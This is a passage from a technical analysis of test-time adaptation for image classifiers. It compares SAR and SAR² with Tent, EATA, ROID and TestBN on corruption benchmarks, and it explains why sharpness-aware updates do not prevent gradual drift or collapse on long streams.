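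SAR² scored 4 to 19 points above SAR in the six settings of the table. The largest gain, from 34.5 to 53.8 per cent, was on single images with the group-normalised ResNet-50. Some of the improvement may come from SAR²'s step size, which is four or five times SAR's. The feature penalties also help without sharpness-aware updates. On ordinary shuffled streams, adding only the inequity penalty to Tent raised accuracy from 25.1 to 48.9 per cent for the ResNet-50 and from 47.9 to 59.3 per cent for the vision transformer.

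Adapting continuously through all 15 corruptions is a harder test than resetting to the source weights before each one. The table shows average accuracy (%) on images sorted by class, first with resets and then without.

| Network | Stream | Source model | Tent | EATA | ROID | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (group norm) | Separate | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 39.5 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
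| ResNet-50 (group norm) | Continuous | 30.6 | 0.4 | 23.1 | 39.6 | 27.4 | 49.3 |
| ViT-Base | Separate | 29.9 | 47.3 | 49.9 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| ViT-Base | Continuous | 29.9 | 2.3 | 15.7 | 56.8 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

Continuous adaptation lowered SAR's accuracy on the ResNet-50 by almost 10 points, to below that of the source model. SAR scored 3.0 per cent on zoom blur and 0.9 on pixelated images, where the source model scored 24.9 and 28.4, but it scored 70.6 on the brightness changes that came between them. The recovery reset fired only three times in all of SAR's experiments, and apparently never in this case. On the vision transformer, keeping its weights improved SAR's accuracy.

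SAR² lost only 2.4 points on the ResNet-50 and 1.2 on the vision transformer, so its penalties seem to slow the accumulation of errors considerably, but they set no fixed limit on it. The penalties may also barely respond if a model with 1,000 classes starts to give every image the same label, because only one of the 1,000 stored average vectors changes. The stream is also short, about a tenth of a CCC run if each corruption contributes its 50,000 images.

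### SAR on long streams

Lim and colleagues ran SAR on the full CCC benchmark with a batch-normalised ResNet-50. The table shows average accuracy (%) over nine runs at each difficulty.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
| ETA | 43.24 | 19.03 | 0.32 |
| SAR | 37.94 | 22.25 | 2.03 |
| ETA with resets every 1,000 steps | 49.47 | 39.42 | 9.77 |

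Unlike ETA, SAR outperformed the source model at all three difficulties. SAR and ETA use the same entropy threshold, but SAR also freezes the top layers and can reset, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sharpness term. Periodic resets did far better than SAR at every difficulty.

SAR compares less favourably with TestBN. On the fastest CCC-Medium run, Sójka and colleagues measured an accuracy of 22.3 per cent for SAR, 27.3 for TestBN and 16.8 for the source model. With batches of 10, SAR scored 20.3 and TestBN 22.5. SAR's updates therefore made the model worse over the run as a whole, and SAR beat the source model only because it recomputed the normalisation statistics.

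SAR's learning helped more on repeated streams. Over 20 passes with batches of 64, its accuracy was 39.9 per cent on ImageNet-C, against 31.4 for TestBN, and 59.2 on DomainNet-126, against 54.4. But when Lim and colleagues repeated four domains of ImageNet-D109, which has 109 classes, SAR's accuracy fell from 40.9 per cent on the first pass to 33.1 on the twentieth, just above the source model's 32.5.

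Neither team ran SAR on CCC with the group or layer normalisation that Niu and colleagues designed it for, so these scores may understate its performance. But batch normalisation cannot be the only problem, because SAR also fell below the source model on the group-normalised ResNet-50 in the continuous test.

### One bad step and the sum of many

Flatness limits the harm a single step can do. As the weights move continuously, an image's predicted class can change only by passing through a tie between the top two classes. At a tie, no probability exceeds one half, so the entropy is at least ln 2 (about 0.69). If the image's entropy stays below ln 2 everywhere within distance ρ of the current weights, no step of length ρ or less can change its predicted class.

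On the gentle curve above, the highest entropy within 0.05 of the starting weight is 0.19, so no single step of that length can change the predicted class. But other images share the weight, and if they drive seven such steps in the same direction, the weight falls from 0.35 to zero, and an eighth step changes the predicted class. SAR measures flatness around the current weights at each step, and its loss has no term that compares them with the source weights.

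This gap is large on a long stream. At SAR's step size of 0.00025 for a ResNet-50, a gradient of length 1 moves the weights by 0.00025, so ρ equals 200 such steps. If all the steps of a CCC run pointed the same way, they would move the weights 586 times as far as ρ, and momentum could increase this distance tenfold. The drift limit η · G · T applies to SAR as well as Tent, provided that G also covers gradients at the shifted weights, and it still grows with the length of the stream.

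A model in a flat region of the entropy surface is also not necessarily accurate. Small changes to the weights of a fully collapsed model leave its entropy near zero, so it is in a very flat region. Niu and colleagues plotted the entropy around the adapted weights and found a wider low-entropy region for SAR than for Tent, but such a plot does not distinguish an accurate model from a collapsed one.
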